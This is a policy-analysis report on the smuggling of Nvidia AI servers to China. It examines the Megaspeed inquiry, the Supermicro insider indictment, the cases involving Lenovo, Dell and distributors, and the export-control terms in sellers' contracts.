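In 2025 Teter learned from an email that Huang and two other senior Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. He understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He spoke to the lawyer and Alice Huang, then to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, about what he called a "strange issue". Kessler referred him to the enforcement staff. When Teter asked them about the Megaspeed investigation, they told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing case.

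A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia contacted the investigators in August 2025 and asked one of them for a meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The staff declined, according to a New York Times report based on unnamed sources and summarised in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Hours after they forwarded Nvidia's emails to Kessler, he told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", the same report said.

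A seller can have a good reason to contact BIS about a customer under investigation. If Nvidia was still supplying Megaspeed in August, it needed to know whether to continue, and BIS tells sellers to submit doubtful cases to it. An Nvidia spokesperson gave a similar explanation, saying the company consults department officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance.

But Nvidia was apparently asking for information about the investigation shortly after its executives had met the person at the centre of it. Anything BIS revealed could have reached Megaspeed. The approach is also harder to explain if Nvidia had already blocked the company in June, because it would have had no sale to decide on. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to contact the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

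Both parties in Congress are now looking into this. Two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Lutnick on 19 November 2026 to ask whether his department had let Nvidia interfere with enforcement, and requested answers and documents by 1 December. The Republican chairmen, Moolenaar and Mast, called for further investigation of whether Huang had Nvidia "take improper actions on behalf of Megaspeed", according to the Select Committee on the CCP. BIS said it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". No public evidence so far shows that Nvidia's approach changed the investigation, and Teter says the enforcement staff told him nothing.

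### What the investigations have established

Megaspeed denies breaking the law. In a statement dated 23 December 2025, it said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out on-site inspections and reviews over six months and had confirmed there was "no evidence of any violations". In November 2026, Nvidia called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Both statements appear in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

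Both statements are doubtful. Malaysia has denied clearing Megaspeed and described its visits to the data centres as routine monitoring. The Commerce and Justice departments were still investigating when Nvidia made its claim. Teter says Megaspeed refused Nvidia access to the Malaysian sites, and Nvidia could hardly have debunked the allegations itself without seeing them. Nvidia's staff may have seen other sites or got in later, but Huang himself testified that Nvidia had grown suspicious of what Megaspeed would not show it.

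On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex, to the Entity List. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse. In the rule, BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Because the wording includes "or becoming", BIS did not have to find that any diversion had taken place, and it did not state in the rule that any had. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never violated US export restrictions, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026).

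The US criminal investigation, led by the Justice Department, has produced no public charges. The departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for any criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Singapore's investigation was also still open in late November, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Public Trust Tracker notes that Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance".

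Singapore is reportedly investigating corporate fraud, including whether Megaspeed misled its suppliers. Nvidia has a better claim to be a victim if Megaspeed lied to its suppliers, but Megaspeed may not have needed to lie if nobody asked the right questions.

No one has proved that any of Megaspeed's chips reached China, either. The Reuters records don't show which orders were fulfilled, who used the computing power, or whether Megaspeed or its suppliers obtained any licences they needed. They also don't confirm that Chinese companies used the servers remotely.

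Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review its compliance and count its GPUs (Cheong 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). The count could be very informative if the firm compares each GPU's built-in identity with the suppliers' sales records. The smuggling allegation would be much weaker if the firm found nearly all of the 136,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia, although the count would not show who had been renting them. If the firm could not find several thousand, Megaspeed would have to explain where they went. Megaspeed is paying for the work, so the result would be more convincing if BIS or the Singaporean authorities checked a random sample themselves.

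## The diversion charges against people at Supermicro

US prosecutors allege that a Supermicro co-founder who sat on its board helped a customer deceive the company's compliance staff. Companies design compliance programmes mainly to catch dishonest buyers. If the allegations are true, Supermicro's staff also had to catch a board member who could learn how the checks worked and wanted the sales to go through.

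The main evidence is an indictment that a federal court in Manhattan unsealed on 19 March 2026. One of the three defendants has since pleaded guilty, but the other two have not been tried, so most of the details remain allegations.

### How the orders allegedly reached China

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw helped found Supermicro in 1993 and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

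The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of these servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to agree on how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China they should go.

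These looked like ordinary sales to a customer in Southeast Asia in Supermicro's books. Depending on the country, such a sale may not have needed a licence at the time, so the only checks before delivery may have been Supermicro's own.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, or roughly 5,000 eight-GPU servers if each cost half a million dollars. Prosecutors don't say how many went to China in total, but they allege that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about 1,000 servers in three weeks, some seven times Company-1's average rate of buying over the two years. Such a surge deserved a close look, although honest buyers also had a reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May.

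### How the defendants allegedly got past each control

As Company-1 bought more, Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say the defendants got around each check.

| Control | What it should have established | How the defendants allegedly defeated it |
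|---|---|---|
| Order review | Who would use the servers | False records and messages named Company-1 as the end user |
| Holds on shipments | Whether Company-1 could answer the compliance team's questions | Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds removed |
| Data-centre check | Whether Company-1 had room for the servers | Chang helped produce false leases |
| Company audits, including one in August 2025 | Whether the servers were still in Southeast Asia | Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped manage access, and the defendants set out dummy servers |
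| Commerce Department inspection, December 2025 | Whether the servers were still in Southeast Asia | Sun relabelled dummy servers and made false statements to the inspecting officer |

The false leases should have been the easiest to expose, perhaps with just a call to the building's owner. About 5,000 servers would draw some 51 megawatts before cooling, even if they were all H100 machines, and only a large data centre has that much spare power.

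Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers, replicas that did not work, so an auditor would also have discovered the deception by switching one on. The dummies from the August audit were in a rented warehouse, which also needed explaining. Company-1 might have been waiting for a data centre to open, but few companies would choose to leave hardware this expensive idle for months.

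An honest audit in August could still have stopped later orders, but the servers allegedly diverted in April and May had already been gone for about three months.

It is unclear whether the dummies fooled the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing them for the December inspection, and prosecutors brought charges three months later. Officials may already have suspected that the servers were fake.

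### Who has pleaded guilty and who awaits trial

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The March indictment included only the first three charges. His plea makes it much harder to dispute that there was a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did.

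Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious count. The court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and does not appear to have been arrested since.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It alleges that a Chinese electronics executive conspired to divert servers while working on behalf of Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

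Supermicro had said in November that Megaspeed "is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer". Both that statement and the new allegation could be true, because an executive working for Megaspeed could have obtained servers through another company. If so, a Supermicro reviewer searching the customer list for Megaspeed would have found nothing.

### What Supermicro's investigation found

Supermicro first responded that it was not a defendant and that the alleged conduct broke its policies and was an attempt to get around its controls. It put Liaw and Chang on leave, dropped Sun as a contractor and later cut ties with all three. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors that the company was a victim.

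Two independent directors then led an internal investigation, with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and forensic accountants from AlixPartners. On 20 August, Supermicro (2026) announced that they had found no evidence that any "current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme. They also did not find that the company had "directly sold" controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations".

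These findings help Liang and the other executives who remain, but they do little to show that the controls worked. The first finding doesn't cover Liaw, who was no longer part of senior management by then. The second would be true even if every allegation in the indictment were true, because Supermicro sold directly to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, and nobody has said that Company-1 was on a restricted list.

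The company also disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development, dismissing some, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It did not say how many there were or what they had done. Some of the breaches may have been minor and unrelated to Company-1. But if several people in three departments ignored the rules on controlled servers, Supermicro's problem was wider than two dishonest employees and a contractor.

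The investigators praised the compliance staff for acting in good faith and recommended improvements, which the board adopted in full. Supermicro has not published the recommendations. It had already promoted Deanna Luna, its vice president of global trade and sanctions compliance, to acting chief compliance officer. National Law Review notes that the company also advertised several trade compliance jobs. More staff should help, though failing to notice problems was apparently not the compliance team's main difficulty with Company-1.

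### Earlier warnings

This was the second time in two years that an internal investigation had cleared Supermicro's management. The first followed the sudden resignation of its auditor, EY, in 2024. In that investigation, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). Prosecutors say the smuggling scheme was under way during that review.

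Eleven transactions were too few to rule out a problem. If one export in ten had been part of a scheme, a random sample of 11 would have included none of those exports almost a third of the time. Even a reviewer who picked an order from Company-1 might have seen only false documents. Tech Monitor reports that some of the conclusions relied on earlier compliance assessments instead of new work.

The 2024 review sensibly recommended separating the roles of chief compliance officer and general counsel and expanding the legal and compliance teams. At about the same time, Nvidia reportedly asked Supermicro to spot-check its customers in Southeast Asia. Supermicro's managers therefore had reason to examine a fast-growing customer there well before the surge in spring 2025.

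In 2006, Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting motherboards to Iran through a buyer in the United Arab Emirates. It paid a $150,000 criminal fine and a civil penalty to BIS. The quantities were tiny compared with those in the current case, and a 20-year-old conviction is weak evidence about the company's present controls. But Supermicro has known since at least then that an intermediary can hide where goods are going.

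Liaw left Supermicro during an accounting scandal, for which the company paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $17.5 million in 2020. He returned as a consultant in 2021, later became a senior vice president and rejoined the board in December 2023. The directors thereby gave a sales executive more authority over the company that was supposed to check his sales. AsiaOne reports that prosecutors date the start of the scheme to around October 2023, about two months before he rejoined the board, so the directors can't be blamed for missing it then.

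### The cases in Taiwan

In a separate case that also involves insiders, Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 over 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Gerut (2026), in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its*. Forged records of data-centre inspections allegedly helped get the servers cleared for shipment. Customs officers intercepted 56 of them, but the other 74 reached China, where they would be worth about $74 million at the reported grey-market price.

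The defendants include two former Supermicro employees in Taiwan and a former Nvidia employee there. They face charges of forgery and breach of trust. In July, Taiwanese authorities had detained four Supermicro employees and an Nvidia employee for questioning. The Nvidia employee is presumably the one they later charged. In its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), Supermicro told customers that the authorities had confirmed the company was not a target.

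The Nvidia employee's alleged involvement matters because Nvidia might otherwise be a useful check on its server makers. If a dishonest salesperson at Supermicro forges an inspection record, someone at Nvidia could ask to see the site. That check fails if the person at Nvidia is part of the scheme. Public accounts don't make clear what the employee allegedly did, and one case is weak evidence about Nvidia's staff in general.

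Customs stopped 43 percent of the servers after the companies' checks had apparently failed. That supports the argument that governments need their own inspections, although customs officers missed more than half.

### Official action against the company

No authority has charged Supermicro over the diversion of AI servers, and BIS does not appear to have fined it. But a federal grand jury in New York subpoenaed the company for documents about the defendants, and the SEC has asked for documents about its customers, including Company-1. Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia, which they are treating as a witness, and reportedly want information about diverted Supermicro products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

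Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in November 2026 that Supermicro had given investigators only "limited cooperation", and that Singapore had first raised the matter with US authorities in July 2025. Supermicro says it has engaged with every request from Singapore. Both accounts could be true, since a company can respond to every request without giving investigators the information they want.

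Six days after the charges became public, shareholders also sued Supermicro, Liang and the finance chief, David Weigand, in a *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026). The suit is a private claim under securities law, so it would not directly settle whether Supermicro broke export rules.

Being a victim would not necessarily protect Supermicro from BIS penalties. Liaw was a director and senior executive, so his knowledge could count as the company's. American courts sometimes make an exception for employees who act against their employer's interests, but Supermicro received the money from these sales, and prosecutors say the defendants wanted to increase revenue. If BIS could show that the servers were always bound for China, it might not need to prove knowledge. The maximum civil penalty on $510 million of servers would be about $1 billion.

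### A deceived company or a weak one

The best evidence that insiders deceived Supermicro is that they allegedly went to the trouble of staging thousands of dummy servers and forging leases. They would have had no reason to do so if the sales team could ignore the compliance team. The compliance staff evidently had the power to hold up shipments and used it.

On the other hand, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor to inspect his own customer, and he and Liaw allegedly got holds removed. A company with strong controls would not let salespeople influence who audits their customers or whether holds are removed. The size of the sales also counts against Supermicro. A good forgery can get one order past a careful reviewer, but it is less likely to explain the $2.5 billion worth of servers that Company-1 bought over two years.

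Both readings may be partly true, but the second seems somewhat more likely to explain why the scheme lasted so long. That judgement could change if it turns out that the compliance team chose the auditor and Chang secretly corrupted him, because Supermicro would then have had the right rule but a dishonest auditor.

### Controls that would settle the question

A compliance programme can still work under a dishonest executive if some of its checks do not depend on him or his subordinates. Three kinds of control would help show whether Supermicro had such checks.

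The most informative evidence is probably Supermicro's record of the shipments its compliance team held. For each hold, the company should be able to show who asked to lift it, who agreed and what they had read. For example, if compliance staff released most of Company-1's held shipments after reading convincing false leases, they were deceived, but if they did so because Liaw called to complain, the sales side had too much power. Supermicro could publish a summary of these records without naming junior staff, and some of the records may become public at Liaw's trial. His lawyer has argued that the grand jury subpoena could produce documents that help the defence.

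Only compliance staff should be able to release a hold, and their chief should report to the independent directors. Reporting to the full board would not have been enough here, because Liaw sat on it. Liang and his wife and co-founder, Sara Liu, are still members. That is not evidence against either of them, but a compliance officer may find it awkward to question a large sale in front of the company's founders.

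Outside auditors are useful only if the sales team has no part in choosing them. The independent directors could hire the auditors, change them regularly and send them without warning the customer or the salesperson. The auditors should also confirm leases directly with landlords. If Supermicro already had these rules in 2025, Chang must have broken them to get a friendly auditor; otherwise, he may only have needed to suggest one.

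Serial-number checks would have to go beyond reading stickers. An auditor could switch on a random sample of servers and check the identities built into their GPUs. If a tenth of the machines in a warehouse were dummies, testing 50 would miss every dummy only about once in 200 attempts. Testing one or two would probably be enough if nearly all of them were dummies. If Supermicro's instructions to its auditors in August 2025 required a test like this, someone must have ignored them or faked the results. But if the instructions only required auditors to count boxes and read labels, the dummy servers passed because of a weakness that the company could have fixed.

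## Sales through Lenovo, Dell and distributors

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that people inside the company helped a customer deceive the company. In most other cases the buyer lies without inside help, and the seller sees little more than a company name, a stated end user and a payment. Lenovo saw little more than that when it sold 60 H100 baseboards to Hao Global, the Houston shell company, in October 2024.

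### What Hao Global told Lenovo

Those 60 baseboards were the start of a much larger deal. According to The Wire China, Hao Global's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, said in his plea agreement that he had agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs from Lenovo for about $160 million. Two Chinese companies paid for them through intermediaries in five places, including Thailand and Taiwan. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million by wire from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, which announced the case as "Operation Gatekeeper". Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The US attorney in charge called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster.

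Hsu had told Lenovo that the first order was for a US end user. In January 2025 he ordered another 300 baseboards for $55.6 million and said they were for an AI company in Thailand. The real buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It had wired Hao Global $1.5 million two days before Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three. In February, BIS agents in Atlanta stopped the first 32 boards as Hsu tried to export them.

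Hsu then switched to a network of warehouses around New York. Investigators allege that workers there opened the shipments from Lenovo and covered Nvidia's labels with an invented brand name, SANDKYAN. The ring allegedly declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, probably for shipment on to China. In May 2025 a tip led BIS to a warehouse in New Jersey, where its agents quietly removed the GPUs. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid an undercover agent a $1 million ransom.

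Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of running the relabelling. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who managed a data-centre contractor in Virginia, of organising a team to inspect the GPUs before the ransom was paid. Both have pleaded not guilty.

### What Lenovo could have checked

Lenovo understood the first order to be domestic, so it needed no licence for the sale and had to look into Hsu's story only if there was a red flag. There probably was one, because Hao Global was a shell company spending $10.8 million.

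A few inexpensive checks might have exposed the lie. Lenovo could have called the supposed end user on a number it had found itself. It could have asked which data centre had room for 60 eight-GPU servers, which together draw about 0.6 megawatts before cooling, and who would build them, because a baseboard is useless without the rest of the computer and most end users would buy complete machines.

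Lenovo had more reason to be suspicious of the second order. The same small company now wanted five times as many boards for a different end user in another country. A sale to Thailand ordinarily needed no licence at the time, but it would have needed one if the Thai company had a Chinese parent. The month before, BIS had made uncertainty about the ultimate owner a red flag. Lenovo calls its dealings with Hsu a "standard U.S. domestic sale". That describes the first order well, but it is odd for the second, which Lenovo had been told was for Thailand, even if the boards changed hands in North Carolina.

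Lenovo probably couldn't see the wire transfer from Hong Kong, but if it had asked Hao Global to prove it could afford a $55.6 million order, a recent bank statement would have shown where the deposit came from.

It is also unclear what Lenovo knew after BIS stopped the boards in Atlanta. Hsu apparently kept receiving Lenovo shipments, since investigators say the warehouse workers relabelled them. Lenovo can't be blamed for continuing to ship if BIS kept the detention secret to protect its investigation, but continuing would be very hard to defend if Lenovo knew about it.

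None of this shows that Lenovo knew about the smuggling. Its server division had revenue of $17.7 billion in 2025, so an order of $160 million may not have stood out much. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told The Wire China that Nvidia isn't really to blame if a server maker fails to do its own due diligence, and that the question is whether Lenovo should have done better. Lenovo probably should have done better on the second order.

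After the case, the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advised companies to identify the end user of AI chips even when selling to American buyers. This advice is sensible but not binding.

### An order that sellers refused

Sellers' checks worked in another case that also involved fake Thai customers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes their alleged messages. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for $170 million. The three allegedly faked end-user certificates and discussed how to convince compliance teams that the buyers were in Thailand. When Kelly mentioned another company's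 professional website, pitch decks and financial records, English replied that he had faked his own weeks earlier.

One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. The group then tried to order 500 more servers, and that deal failed too. Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal's account of the criminal complaint. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

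This is some of the best evidence that screening can work against forged papers, and it counts in Supermicro's favour too. The public accounts don't explain what exposed the buyers, so other sellers can't learn much from it. The size of the order may have helped, since sellers ask more questions about an order for 750 servers than one for 60 baseboards.

The alleged conspiracy continued after the orders were refused. The purchases had failed by February 2024, but in March Kelly drafted a pitch for new partners who could find buyers or pose as a front company. Zheng told him to delete every reference to China. The tip to law enforcement was therefore probably more useful than the refusal.

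### When the reseller is the suspect

Prosecutors accuse the reseller itself in the case against Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a small technology company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that Lui and others allegedly bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, named permitted end users in false documents, and sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

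The Justice Department has not said who made the servers. EarthMade offers many Supermicro-based servers and one Dell model on its website, but that doesn't show which company supplied the ones in the indictment.

EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies have no obvious use for AI servers, so these payments would have been a clear warning sign, but the server maker probably did not see them because EarthMade paid it from its own account. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An associate of Lui later told a Malaysian official that the servers had been sent to a buyer in China. If the server maker had asked for the installation address and checked it a few months later, it might have found that the servers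 were gone.

### Dell servers in Russia and Shanghai

Dell's best-known case involves Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the company had exported 1,111 of Dell's advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August of that year. They were worth about $300 million and contained restricted chips from Nvidia or AMD. Many had come to India from Malaysia.

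By then the servers had probably changed hands several times since leaving Dell, which may never have heard of Shreya. Whoever sold Shreya hundreds of AI servers was in the best position to notice that the order was unusually large for a drug company. Drug companies use AI, but few need enough hardware to fill a large data centre. Dell could find out only if Shreya's supplier or a distributor told it.

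Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and Chinese government filings later linked the servers to a Shanghai company, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg could not establish how the Shanghai company got them. The date matters because Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a licence until October 2023.

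In response to reports of diversion, Dell has said that its distributors and resellers must obey export controls and that it may stop dealing with those that don't. Lenovo told The Wire China that it has a "rigorous, industry-leading export compliance program". Both companies publish the export classifications of their products and general commitments to follow trade law. Neither appears to publish how many orders its compliance staff refuse, or whether those staff check the end users of domestic sales. Outsiders therefore know even less about their checks than about Nvidia's, which came up in sworn testimony.

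| Seller | Claimed buyer | Sign missed | Who detected it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, October 2024 | A US end user | A shell company spending $10.8 million | Apparently nobody before delivery | The boards reached Hong Kong, and the shell company's owner later pleaded guilty |
| Lenovo, January 2025 | An AI company in Thailand | A much larger order for a new end user abroad | BIS, in Atlanta | BIS detained the first 32 boards |
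| Unnamed maker, through EarthMade | Permitted end users | Payments from shipping companies, which only EarthMade and its bank could easily see | Not public | Lui faces three charges |
| A California server maker, 2023 | Companies in Thailand | None, as far as is known | The sellers | The orders failed, and three people face charges |
| Dell, through intermediaries | An Indian drug company | Far more servers than the business seemed to need | Journalists | The servers had already reached Russia |

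### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Hsu had to lie because his real customers were in China, but a Chinese company can buy the same hardware openly through a subsidiary in California. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in the state, RiCloud AI and Aivres.

RiCloud AI, a San Jose company owned by Yuxing InfoTech of Shenzhen, is one of Nvidia's "preferred partners". *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia treats its sales to RiCloud as domestic. That is correct under export law, because the 2023 ownership rule does not cover deliveries inside the United States. Nvidia can sell RiCloud a server in San Jose without a licence, but would need one to ship the same server to a RiCloud office in Manila. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) notes that US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing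 of any violation.

The question of a licence comes up when the hardware leaves the country. RiCloud recently agreed to lease Nvidia-powered servers to a Taiwanese whiskey company for $120 million, according to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026). That is nearly 200 times the $609,000 profit the whiskey company made last year. The company may have investors and be planning to become a cloud company, but a seller that knew about the lease would have good reason to ask who was paying and who would use the servers.

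A New York Times investigation, summarised by Asia Times, found that Aivres, the server maker that supplied much of Megaspeed's hardware, had shipped technology worth at least $5.6 billion to Southeast Asia in just under two years, up to February 2026. Computers with Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that. Aivres used to carry the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, but changed it after the US government put companies in the Inspur group on the Entity List in March 2023. Kommersant reports that Aivres itself is not on the list and has Nvidia's highest partner status.

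Every step in such a chain may have been legal. Nvidia could sell to Aivres in California, Aivres could in many cases ship to a Malaysian cloud company without a licence, and the cloud company could rent the servers to Chinese tenants. A seller that checks only whether its own sale is lawful would find nothing wrong, even though Chinese companies end up with the computing power. Supporters of a limited duty can fairly reply that this is a gap in the law, which BIS partly closed in November 2026.

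Nvidia can influence these later sales, however. According to Deutscher, the Financial Times reported on 25 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its GPUs to four Southeast Asian countries. If Nvidia can stop its partners' shipments to whole countries, it could presumably also ask a Chinese-owned partner for a list of its customers.

### Why distributors have less reason to ask

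Distributors have the weakest incentives in the chain to prevent diversion. They tend to compete on price, so they earn little on each sale, and they may deal only with another reseller. A smuggler can offer them much more than an honest customer would. Greg Thomas, whose company sells a service that monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that "The money is just too good." Suppose a distributor sells a server for $500,000 and keeps $25,000. A smuggler who can resell it in China for $1 million can easily offer $550,000, which would triple the distributor's profit to $75,000.

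Many diverted orders are also too small to attract attention. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-GPU server, and no distributor would send an inspector abroad for an order that small.

Careful distributors also can't stop a smuggler on their own. If each distributor has an 80 percent chance of refusing a suspicious buyer, a buyer who approaches five of them still has about a two-in-three chance of finding one that accepts. If one does, those that refused lose the sale and the servers still go to China.

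Distributors could help by reporting suspicious buyers to BIS, as Nvidia and Supermicro did in the case of the fake Thai customers. But reporting can lead to legal bills. 2CRSi, which makes servers with Nvidia chips, disclosed in October 2026 that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client "we ourselves had reported to the authorities", Deutscher writes. Investigators can hardly pursue a tip without asking for records, and a subpoena for documents is not an accusation. Still, a small distributor might turn the buyer away without reporting it, to avoid the expense.

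The pressure on distributors has probably grown since BIS announced its November rule. CNBC reported that companies had put an unusually high number of Nvidia GPUs up for sale, including thousands of B300s, apparently because they had intended them for data centres with Chinese tenants. The sellers need new buyers quickly, and a distributor that finds a buyer may have little time to check who it is.

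## Resale bans, end-user certificates and audit rights in sales contracts

A distributor in a hurry to sell has little reason to check its buyer unless its supplier insists. The supplier can do so through the sales contract, for example by restricting resale or reserving the right to inspect the distributor's records. But a contract generally binds only the companies that agree to it, and an AI server may be sold several times.

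### What sellers have put in writing

The contracts for the largest AI hardware deals are private, and Nvidia does not appear to publish its terms with server makers. Published standard terms vary widely.

Supermicro's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) are among the weakest of these contracts. Both sides promise to obey export law and to sign any export documents the other needs. The buyer does not have to name an end user, pass the terms on to later buyers or let anyone inspect its records. These terms date from December 2020, almost two years before the first AI chip controls, and Supermicro may well use stricter ones for AI servers.

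Dell demands much more in its *Reseller Terms of Sale* for India, dated November 2024. Distributors must screen their customers and keep sales and end-use records for ten years. They may not unpack or dismantle products for resale without Dell's approval, which would rule out the kind of relabelling that investigators allege in Operation Gatekeeper. They must also cover Dell's costs if their export violations lead to claims against it. The terms ban any transfer to Russia. Dell issued this version about a week after Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had sent Dell servers there, though earlier versions may have contained the same ban.

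Several other published documents cover narrower kinds of business. Dell's *Reseller Terms of Sale (China)* (2024) apply to distributors in mainland China. Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025) apply to its web shop, and its *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) apply to customers who pay for technical support. xByte Technologies, a Florida company that sells Nvidia GPUs, has its customers sign an *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026).

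| Term | Example | What the buyer promises | Who can enforce it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on resale | Nvidia's web shop | To buy for its own use only | Nvidia can cancel the first buyer's orders and claim an indemnity |
| Named end user | Dell, China | To give the end user's name and address when ordering | Dell can reject the order, and owes no warranty on equipment moved from its site without consent |
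| Duty to pass terms on | Dell, India | To bind end users to equally strict export terms | Dell can end the distributor's contract or enforce the terms directly against the end user |
| Audit right | Dell, India | To open its records and premises to Dell | Dell can treat a refusal as a serious breach of contract |
| Duty to report | xByte Technologies | To report any possible export violation | xByte can stop shipments if it has reason to expect a violation |
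| Right to end support | Nvidia's support terms | To register the hardware's installation address | Nvidia can withhold support from unregistered hardware, and support ends if the hardware changes hands |

The audit rights are less useful against smugglers than they look. Dell's auditors can enter the places where a distributor keeps its records, but the servers rarely run there. They might learn from an invoice that a server went to a data centre in Mumbai, but not whether it is still there.

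Under Nvidia's support terms, the customer and an Nvidia account manager take an inventory of the hardware itself each year, and Nvidia can check it on site. But Nvidia included this right so that it could collect support fees. A customer with more machines than it has paid to support owes the difference. The terms set no penalty for having too few, which is what an inventory would show if the customer had diverted some. Nvidia could still use the visit to ask where the missing machines are.

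Sellers already routinely require buyers to name their end users as a condition of a discount. Under Ingram Micro's *Sales Terms and Conditions*, a buyer that gets a manufacturer's special price may have to sell only to named end users, disclose their details so that the manufacturer can verify them, and hand over copies of its invoices. A manufacturer that imposes these terms to protect a discount could reasonably impose them on sales of controlled hardware too.

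### What an end-user certificate leaves out

Some sellers use forms that are much less detailed than the end-user certificate BIS recommends. The xByte form, for example, has a space for the customer's address but none for an end user or an installation site.

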